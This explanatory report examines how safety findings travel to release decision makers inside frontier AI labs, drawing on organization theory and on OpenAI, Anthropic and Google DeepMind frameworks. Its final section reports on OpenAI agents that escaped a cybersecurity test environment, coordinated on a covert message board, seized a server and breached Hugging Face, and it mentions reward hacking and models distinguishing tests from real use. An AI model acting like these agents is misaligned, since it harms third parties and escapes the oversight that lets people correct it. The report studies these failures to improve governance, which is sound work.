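# How safety findings reach decision makers inside AI labs

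## What is a safety finding, who decides on a release, and why does structure matter?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test each new model before they offer it to the public. Some tests measure whether the model can help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. A safety finding is any result or observation, from these tests or from ordinary use, that suggests a model could cause serious harm, or that the way the company tests or uses it could.

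The people who make such findings seldom have the authority to act on them. That authority belongs to decision makers, any person or body that can release, delay, restrict or stop a model or a run (one session of training or testing). Their best-known choice is the release decision, which is whether to make a model available outside the company and on what conditions. But staff may use a model inside the company for weeks or months before any release, and this internal deployment can also do harm, with fewer outsiders watching.

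Most leading companies have put some of their intentions in writing in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Findings sometimes change releases. According to the same report, several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

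How a finding gets from the tester to the decision is much less clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25 per cent for describing its governance, because the company outlined a process of planning, evaluating and deciding without enough detail on which bodies take part. The company wrote that findings "might prompt discussions" in a central review. Researchers have neglected the matter too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, but left out communication, recording and reporting to keep the job manageable.

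### One finding on its way to a decision

In an imaginary case, a red-teamer asks an unreleased model, in fifty separate attempts, for help with a step in making a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses or gives a useless answer in 47 attempts and gives what looks like working help in the other three. The table shows the route this finding takes, which is also imaginary. Real companies have their own committees and officers, and their own names for them.

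| Person | What this person must know in order to act | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer | That three successes in fifty are worth reporting, and to whom | Head of evaluations |
| Biosecurity specialist | The full text of the three answers, and what a novice could already find elsewhere | Red-teamer, for the text |
| Head of evaluations | Which version of the model the red-teamer used, which safeguards were on, and whether other tests agree | Red-teamer, training engineers, other testers |
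| Safeguards engineer | Which prompts worked, and how much legitimate research a filter would block | Red-teamer, product staff |
| Keeper of the safety framework | Whether the result crosses a threshold, and what the company must then do | Specialist, head of evaluations |
| Launch manager | How long a fix would take, and which customers a restriction would affect | Safeguards engineer |
| Decision maker | How severe the harm could be, how sure the testers are, who disagrees, and what each option would cost | Everyone above, in pieces |

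Almost everyone in the table depends on knowledge that someone else has. *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper that applies organization theory to teams of AI agents, makes the general point that the division of labour determines what information each role encounters. For example, the launch manager sees a transcript only if someone brings one, and the red-teamer may not know that a launch date exists.

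Some handovers are requests for help, as when the red-teamer asks the specialist to read the three answers. Others are escalations, in which the person holding the finding passes it to someone with more authority because she cannot or should not settle it herself. She should be able to tell which kind the case calls for from the company's decision rights, its written rules on who may decide, who must be consulted and who may veto. Some companies also have an internal audit function, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks.

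Even the number needs interpreting. Three successes in fifty attempts make 6 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 1 to about 17 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). If the red-teamer made another 450 attempts and 27 succeeded, the range would shrink to roughly 4 to 8.5 per cent. Even a precise rate can be described in different ways. If the rate is exactly 6 per cent and the attempts are independent, someone who tries twelve times has about a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.94¹²) of getting at least one working answer. The company could truthfully say either that the model withholds help 94 per cent of the time or that it is more likely than not to help anyone who asks twelve times.

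*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that proving a model has an ability does not establish how often the model will use it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the conditions of its release would allow the feared harm. The decision maker therefore needs much more information than the test result, and will have limited time to absorb it.

### Limited attention

In a 1971 talk on how to design organizations, the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an organization rich in information will be short of attention. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, relays Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether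 the officials who read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume.

Simon concluded that an information system should condense information. In a passage quoted in *Information and Attention*, he says that a designer should care most about how much information the system can keep from taking up other people's attention, and that starting with the information it will supply is backwards. This is sound advice for safety findings, because a decision maker won't read any of fifty transcripts unless somebody condenses them to a page. The danger is that whoever writes the page also decides what the decision maker will never see, and if she leaves out the wrong thing, nobody at the top will be able to notice.

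The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel, was less keen on leanness. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch held that organizations need some redundancy and a less hierarchical network, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate relevant information. Deutsch also divided attention into steps: noticing that something does not fit, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying out the response and learning from the result. A finding can fail at any of these steps. For example, a director might open the report on the three answers but forget about it within days.

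### Galbraith's argument

In *Organization Design*, Galbraith (1974) drew on Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning to explain why an organization's form depends on how uncertain its work is. His explanation is the core of the information-processing view, the theory that an organization's structure should match the amount of information its tasks require people to exchange.

He defines task uncertainty as the gap between the information needed to do a task and the information the organization already has. People who understand a task before they begin can plan most of it in advance. Otherwise, what they learn along the way forces changes in schedules, priorities and staffing, and they must tell the other people affected by each change. This leads to his central claim that the more uncertain the task, the more information decision makers must process during the work to reach a given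 level of performance.

Organizations start with ways of coordinating that take little effort. A rule takes the least, because it fixes the response to a foreseeable situation so that nobody needs to discuss it. For example, a lab might rule that any model which gives working help in more than 10 per cent of attempts must wait for a new safeguard. But rules cover only what their writers foresaw. This one doesn't clearly settle the imaginary finding, because the estimate of 6 per cent is below the threshold but the plausible range extends well above it.

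When no rule fits a case, the employee refers it up the hierarchy until it reaches a manager with authority over all the units involved. This works as long as such exceptions are rare. As they become more common, organizations add goal setting. Managers specify a result, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers by a certain date, and let employees choose how to achieve it, so that employees don't have to refer every choice upward.

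Galbraith argues that these basic means work only as long as the hierarchy can handle the number of exceptions that arise. Past a certain level of uncertainty, managers are overloaded and their answers come too late to be useful. In a lab, the managers who receive the red-teamer's exception also receive exceptions about computing budgets, customers and hiring, so a safety finding may be delayed by matters that have little to do with safety.

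An organization in this position has four remedies. Two of them reduce the amount of information it has to process.

- **Slack** is spare time, staff or budget that lets an organization absorb the unexpected. If the test schedule has three free weeks in it, the specialist can read the answers and the engineer can build a filter without anyone renegotiating the launch. The cost is the idle time and money.
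- **Self-contained units** have all the specialists they need, so that they depend less on other units. A model team with its own red-teamers, biosecurity specialist and safeguards engineer could work through most of the table within one group. It would lose some of the depth that comes from putting all the specialists together, and its testers would answer to the person who wants to launch.

The other two raise the organization's capacity to process information.

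- **Vertical information systems** collect information at lower levels and bring it to higher ones. A findings tracker is one example, and an alert that pages a manager is another. They cost money to build and, as Simon's foreign office learned, they can deliver more than the reader can absorb.
- **Lateral relations** are links between units that do not pass through their common superior. The simplest is direct contact between two people who share a problem. Beyond that come liaison roles, temporary task forces, standing teams and full-time integrators, at rising cost in people's time.

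Unlike the other mechanisms in Galbraith's account, lateral relations move decisions down to where the information already is. A company can let a cross-team group choose a filter this way. But if its framework reserves the release decision for an executive or a board, the company may not want the group to make that decision. The group can then prepare the decision, but somebody must still take its conclusion to the executive or board.

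Galbraith argued that an organization that adopts none of the four remedies will get slack anyway, as missed deadlines, overspent budgets or lower standards, because the demand for information and the capacity to handle it always come into balance somehow. This may be the theory's most useful claim for anyone studying AI labs. Where a launch date is hard to move, standards drop instead, with fewer attempts per test, a less thorough expert review, or a summary that nobody checks against the transcripts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management.

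### Fit, and information that more data cannot clarify

Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, generalized the argument. According to Crowston (1987), in *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design*, they assumed that organizations must deal with uncertainty in their work, can usefully be regarded as systems that process information, and consist of groups or departments. From these assumptions they derived the claim that an organization is effective when its capacity to process information matches what its work requires. Too little capacity leaves people deciding without knowledge they need, and too much wastes money and attention on coordination. No single structure is therefore best, but a given kind of work has a set of structures that suit it. A lab that sends its chief executive either every odd transcript or none has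 misjudged the match.

Several studies from the 1970s and early 1980s found that people whose work is more varied and less predictable exchange more information, which supports part of the theory. Counting messages cannot establish the theory's larger claim that organizations with a good fit perform better.

In a related school of thought, Huber and McDaniel's *The Decision-Making Paradigm of Organizational Design* (1986) argued that organizations in hostile, complex and turbulent surroundings should arrange themselves primarily around making decisions. The imaginary lab would then start with what the decision maker must know, in the bottom row of the table, and work back to who has to supply it.

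All this assumes that people know what they need to find out. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, pointed out that managers often do not. They compared uncertainty to a game of twenty questions, in which each reply brings the player closer to the answer. Equivocality is disagreement or confusion about what information means. More data may not help, and may even add to the confusion. People resolve equivocality by talking until they agree on what the problem is.

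The distinction yields four situations, which a lab could meet in a single week:

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **High equivocality** | The test results are complete, but managers disagree about how much risk is acceptable. They need to argue it out. | The three working answers: nobody knows the true rate, and people disagree about what any rate would mean. They need new data and discussion together. |
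| **Low equivocality** | A known weakness comes back after an update. A standing procedure is enough. | Everyone agrees that a filter must block a certain type of request, and nobody has measured how often it does. They need a test. |

Different structures suit different cells. Daft and Lengel ranked means of communication by richness, their word for the capacity to change someone's understanding quickly. Face-to-face talk came first, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents and bare numbers. They ranked organizational structures similarly, from group meetings, which are best at resolving equivocality, through integrators, direct contact, planning and special reports to formal information systems and rules. These means do not readily replace one another. A meeting may get a biologist and a launch manager to agree on what 6 per cent means, which a tracker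 will not do, but it is a poor way to pass on the thousands of results that a tracker can hold.

Daft and Lengel called this ordering tentative and said nobody had tested it empirically. It fits earlier research showing that people move from written rules to personal exchange as their work becomes less routine, but it should still count as a well-argued hypothesis.

### Why frontier AI is hard on both counts

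Daft and Lengel expected uncertainty and equivocality to both be high during rapid technological development, in emerging industries and when new products are launched. Frontier AI meets all three conditions, and the details of the field support their expectation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that there is an "evaluation gap", meaning that results of tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Gathering more data, the usual remedy for uncertainty, may not solve this last problem. If the model in the imaginary case behaved more cautiously because the prompts looked like a test, another 450 attempts of the same sort would give a precise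 estimate of its behavior in tests rather than in real use.

On equivocality, Ziosi and colleagues report a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and that emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management or may even undermine it. A car maker with a faulty brake can use long-settled ideas of what counts as a fault, but the imaginary lab has few settled ideas about how much help to a novice is too much.

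Differences between departments add to the difficulty. Daft and Lengel observed that each department develops its own goals, time horizon and jargon, so a scientist may struggle to follow a lawyer's point of view. These differences increase equivocality, while dependence between departments increases uncertainty. The people in the first table differ widely and depend on each other heavily. Daft and Lengel prescribe their most expensive structures for that combination, including full-time integrators, task forces and project teams, along with plenty of data.

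### Lost, changed or overruled

Suppose the company releases the model unaltered and somebody uses it to do harm. Outsiders would see only that the model shipped with a flaw its maker had found. An investigator with access to the company's files could find that this happened in any of three ways.

The finding may never have reached whoever decided on the release. Perhaps the red-teamer logged it in a tracker that no manager reads, or the head of evaluations meant to raise it after the next round of tests, but the launch happened before then.

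The finding may have changed by the time it reached the executives. "Three of fifty, and the specialist thinks two would work" became "a low rate of concerning answers" in the weekly report and "no blocking issues" on the executives' slide. Each writer shortened the text for a busier reader, as Simon recommended, and none of them need have lied.

The decision maker may also have received the finding intact and overruled it, which is not always a mistake. An executive may know that the product will carry a filter that the red-teamer's version lacked, or may correctly judge that the three answers add nothing to what a textbook offers. Overruling is a failure when the finding was sound and the reasons for setting it aside were not. People can tell the difference later only if those reasons were recorded.

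The right fix depends on whether the finding was lost, changed on the way, or understood and overruled. If it was lost, a second route to the decision maker may help. If it changed on the way, a second route helps only if it carries the original evidence or a person who can explain it. If the decision maker understood the finding and overruled it, another route only gives her more to read. In that case, if a fix is needed, it is to change who may veto a decision and who must give reasons.

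Galbraith's theory explains well how findings get lost to overload, and Daft and Lengel explain well how meaning gets muddled between departments. But all three assume that people want the message to get through. Galbraith built his theory to explain coordination, in which an employee refers a problem upward because she cannot continue without an answer. The red-teamer can continue without reporting her three answers, and she may even have reasons to keep quiet. The managers above her may also have reasons not to ask.

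Scholars of organizations have been fairly open about this limit. Crowston, who modelled organizations as agents exchanging messages, wrote that such simple theories have no particular advantage for analysing power or opportunism. He left both out because other features were easier to model and gave clearer conclusions. *Organizational Structure, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, a review of the research since Simon, lists "little focus on informational sources of conflict" among the field's critical issues. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay on Simon's book about organizations as systems of decision-making, is harsher. It finds his confidence in how organizations gather information and reach decisions misplaced after the failures at Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

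Later versions of the theory partly address the problem. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which restates Galbraith's argument and Tushman and Nadler's, separately lists monitoring, incentives and escalation procedures as ways to handle dependencies that neither advance planning nor the exchange of information can manage. In the imaginary lab, these would have to address what the red-teamer risks by reporting and what the launch manager gains if the red-teamer stays silent, which Galbraith's four remedies were not designed to do.

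## How do findings reach release decisions on paper at the leading labs?

The red-teamer with three working answers would first have to find out where to send them, and the obvious place to look is her company's safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features these policies share, meaning plans for people inside and outside the company to monitor whether it follows its policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish enough about their processes for a reader to trace a finding like hers at least part of the way to a release decision.

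### OpenAI's advisory group

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High and a Critical threshold in each area. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

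Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with pass marks the company set in advance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study by outsiders.

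If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the go/no-go decision and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can review them and demand information. The full board can reverse them.

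The imaginary finding would have to be split between the two reports. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because it wants to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The quality of the three answers is therefore what matters for the Capabilities Report, and any refusals among the other 47 attempts count for little. The 6 per cent rate belongs in the Safeguards Report, as evidence of how often the model's refusal training fails. If the red-teamer sends her result only to the people writing one report, the other could go to the advisory group without it.

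OpenAI does not say who writes either report, which is notable because the writers can leave out so much. It gives much more detail about the group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final word within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which in OpenAI's words does not have the ability to "filibuster".

This design can reasonably be defended because it makes one person clearly responsible and prevents a committee from holding up an urgent decision by failing to agree. However, an objection from the group can change the decision only if the chief executive accepts it or the board takes it up. The board committee may require reports from leadership, the same people whose decisions it reviews, but the framework does not expressly oblige anyone to tell the committee each time leadership rejects a recommendation.

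The framework is stronger on record-keeping. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. The red-teamer could learn what happened to her finding by requesting this summary.

OpenAI has a separate route for incidents. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The document mentions an incident response plan, under which staff assess possible safety incidents that come to light through monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. They judge the severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

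OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because it had found that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 and still linked to the 2025 framework.

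Under the old text, the company must halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, so in this case a capability finding seems to have led to the kind of action the text required.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally. It must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

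Internal specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects a majority of the board.

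Sending the feedback along with the report is a sensible precaution. If a specialist complained that the draft understated the three answers, a board member could read the complaint even if the executives disagreed with it. Anthropic also promises to show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees. A red-teamer among them could notice that her finding was missing, which is the sort of redundancy Deutsch recommended.

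On paper, the responsible scaling officer approves relevant decisions on development and deployment, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of possible violations. The officer can presumably also refuse approval. But the policy's governance section does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. It also does not explain who can appoint and dismiss the officer, which matters because a veto would constrain the chief executive less if he or she could replace the officer.

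The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The Trust can also request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic (2026) dates these powers to version 3.2, of 29 April 2026. Outside review is otherwise compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" condition "a very high bar".

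Under this arrangement, a finding about one particular model may come out too late, because Risk Reports do not follow the release calendar. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the imaginary model might be only a modest improvement. The three answers could then appear in the system card, which summarises tests and accompanies a release, or go unmentioned until the next Risk Report, months after the launch. In the meantime, the officer's approval would be the main safeguard. The policy bases that approval on the company's risk assessments but does not specify what the officer must read before a particular launch.

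### Google DeepMind's launch forum

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) gives more detail on how to assess a model than on who decides whether to release it. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff compare its abilities with "critical capability levels", at which it could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. The latest version adds lower "tracked capability levels" for significant harm. Staff use early warning evaluations and set their alert thresholds low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

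After an alert, staff do a closer analysis, consulting internal and external experts as needed, and then prepare a response plan. The plan usually involves adding safeguards and assessing the remaining risk. For a model at a critical level, staff must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

The plan may also be to change the alert threshold, if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but it is also a convenient way to deal with an unwelcome alert, so it matters a lot who must agree to the change.

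In describing these steps, Google DeepMind mostly writes that "we" assess the risk, and once refers to "the appropriate governance function". Google (2026) is more specific about releases. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, while other forums review applications that use them. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, complements these forums. It is much less clear how the council would learn of a disputed finding or whether it could stop a launch. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section "thin", and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

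The table shows the three published routes. Where a company does not name a veto holder, the table lists whoever could apparently stop a release by withholding approval or reversing the decision.

| Company | Reviewer | Decider | Veto holder | Board role | Coverage of internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, by reversing a decision; the advisory group has no veto | Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports | Significant agents that advance the frontier; extra rules for large-scale use at High cyber capability and for all development at Critical |
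| Anthropic | Internal specialists and other staff, usually with outside comments | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The officer, by withholding approval; the board and the Trust if marginal risk is central to the case | The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback | Models with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones |
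| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with outside experts as needed | Launch Review forum | The forum, by withholding approval | Some Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council | "High-risk" internal deployment, for risks from automated research and misalignment |

Other companies have published simpler arrangements. Meta's February 2025 framework left approval to a leadership team, which could also ask for more tests or safeguards. Microsoft's, from the same month, gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance or to their delegates. xAI's August 2025 framework assigned "risk owners" to particular risks. This would give an employee some idea whom to approach, but a risk owner does not necessarily have the authority to stop a release.

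### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Assessors from the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do about safety, with 33 indicators in six areas, but examines the frameworks in less detail.

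Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median governance score was 20 per cent. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have reached 75 per cent, and this 55-percentage-point gap was the largest in the study. Many of the governance arrangements missing at one company therefore exist in writing at another. The assessors suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because companies can copy established models from other industries.

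One of the study's criteria was having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its responsible scaling officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on the criterion of involving internal audit. OpenAI has since begun to let outside assessors work on site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of November 2026, but they do not replace a risk executive who takes part in decisions.

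The assessors also criticized how companies describe difficult choices. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for actions as drastic as pausing development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. OpenAI is at least a partial exception, since its framework states that leadership decides and the advisory group cannot block the decision.

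The study's scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe older documents, because it appeared before Anthropic's comprehensive rewrite of February 2026 and before Google DeepMind added its governance section that April. The study also measures whether a company has written down a commitment without judging the commitment's quality, so a lab with good habits and a short document would score badly.

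### The gap for internal deployment

If the three answers came from a model that only employees use, the red-teamer's finding alone would not require OpenAI or Google DeepMind to add a filter for staff. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High biological threshold needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Google DeepMind explicitly says that its corresponding condition does not apply to internal deployment or further development. Both companies still call for security measures to protect the model from theft.

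This is defensible for biological misuse, since a company knows its employees and can monitor how they use a model. It is much less convincing for misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model can do damage without a malicious user, and inside the company it may have access to code, computing power and the training of later models.

The labs' frameworks partly cover internal deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. Google DeepMind requires an assessment of the remaining risk before "high-risk" internal deployment, once a model reaches the framework's levels for automated research or misalignment. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than earlier ones, or if Anthropic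 is using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

In each case, the closer review happens only if somebody first judges a deployment to be large, high-risk or significantly riskier than before. If that judgement is too optimistic, the review that might have established the risk may never happen. Something similar happened with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

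Another drawback of Anthropic's arrangement is that much of the review comes late. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must reconsider the decisions it has made since the previous report to deploy internal models, and discuss whether they still appear reasonable. The company may learn from this, but the models will already have been in use for weeks or months.

OpenAI has started to add rules for earlier stages. It now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on a framework for this. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI examines a model during development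 if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. The new proposal would make such reviews routine, so a safety finding could enter a formal review before anyone has scheduled a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards.

### What companies must write down by law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out the framework's processes. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what a violation is. A cautious lawyer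 may therefore prefer a promise to escalate findings "as appropriate" over a promise to tell the board within two days, because it is harder to fine a company for breaking the vaguer one.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

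Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate, and they must describe these responsibilities in their frameworks. Of the three sets of rules, the code comes closest to requiring companies to document how a finding should reach decision makers.

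Published frameworks can still give little detail. The section on responsibility in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four short paragraphs. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees risk for European purposes, and the section names no officer or team below the board. Since OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its European framework, regulators may see more detail than employees or the public do. The framework's processes apply to internally deployed models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

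### Whether anyone follows the route

A published framework does not show whether employees follow it, and the SaferAI study acknowledges that its scores share this limitation. The best evidence comes from companies that publish reviews of their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed an autonomy test without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

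Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But omitting these techniques can make a model look less capable than it is, so decision makers could receive a falsely reassuring result even if the reporting process worked as intended. In this case, Anthropic's internal report disclosed the weakness, so its readers could allow for it.

Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, covering procedure but not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that a Risk Report went to the chief executive with the staff's feedback attached, but still not know whether the report included the red-teamer's three answers or whether the chief executive understood them.

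## Where did the warnings stop before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face?

The fullest public record of warnings inside an AI company is about a test, not a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Most of it covers computer security, but it also gives the dates when employees noticed something wrong, the earliest about 46 days before the break-in.

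The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI's release procedure would probably have been little help to an employee who was worried about the model. The other way to raise a concern was through the company's incident response plan, which OpenAI happened to describe in public on 28 May, about two days after the first sighting.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning and failing to act on it are different failures, so it matters who knew what at each date. The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

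| Date | What came to light | Who knew | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI has not named | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity came from an ExploitGym run | On-call responders | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 days before |
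| 16 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then the public | 5 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had probably done it | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days after |

### An unnamed team in May

By 26 May, agents in training had found an unintended way onto the internet. They were also leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not disclosed which team it was, what it wrote down or whom it told. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own summary, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed.

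For those leaders, the finding was lost. The team may have reported it to a research manager who overruled it as unimportant, but OpenAI has published nothing to suggest this.

It is also unclear what the team could decide. It may have had the power to pause the training run, or at least to ask whoever was in charge to pause it. But it probably had no reason to think this sighting was special. Agents often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI describes the fight against it as a constant effort. A team that regularly catches agents looking up answers could easily have treated this case as more of the same.

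The training run could continue without an answer from the team's superiors, so the team had no practical need to escalate. There is also no sign that any rule required the team to tell anyone, since OpenAI is only now developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate.

### The alert of 27 June

A month later, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the internal server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Someone at the company therefore knew most of the important facts two weeks before the breach, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

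OpenAI's word "advised" does not make clear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves. It is also unclear who, if anyone, received the advice.

These responders did not know about the sighting in May, which could have shown them that the behaviour had lasted a month and had occurred in training as well as in tests. They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, because OpenAI describes its staff finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

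More information might not have been enough, though. ExploitGym measures whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a responder would more or less expect alerts about an agent behaving like an attacker. Deciding when the agent has gone too far is a matter of interpretation, which is the equivocality that Daft and Lengel described. A responder would probably have interpreted a second alert of the same kind the same way, but a conversation with someone who studies misaligned models might have led to a different interpretation.

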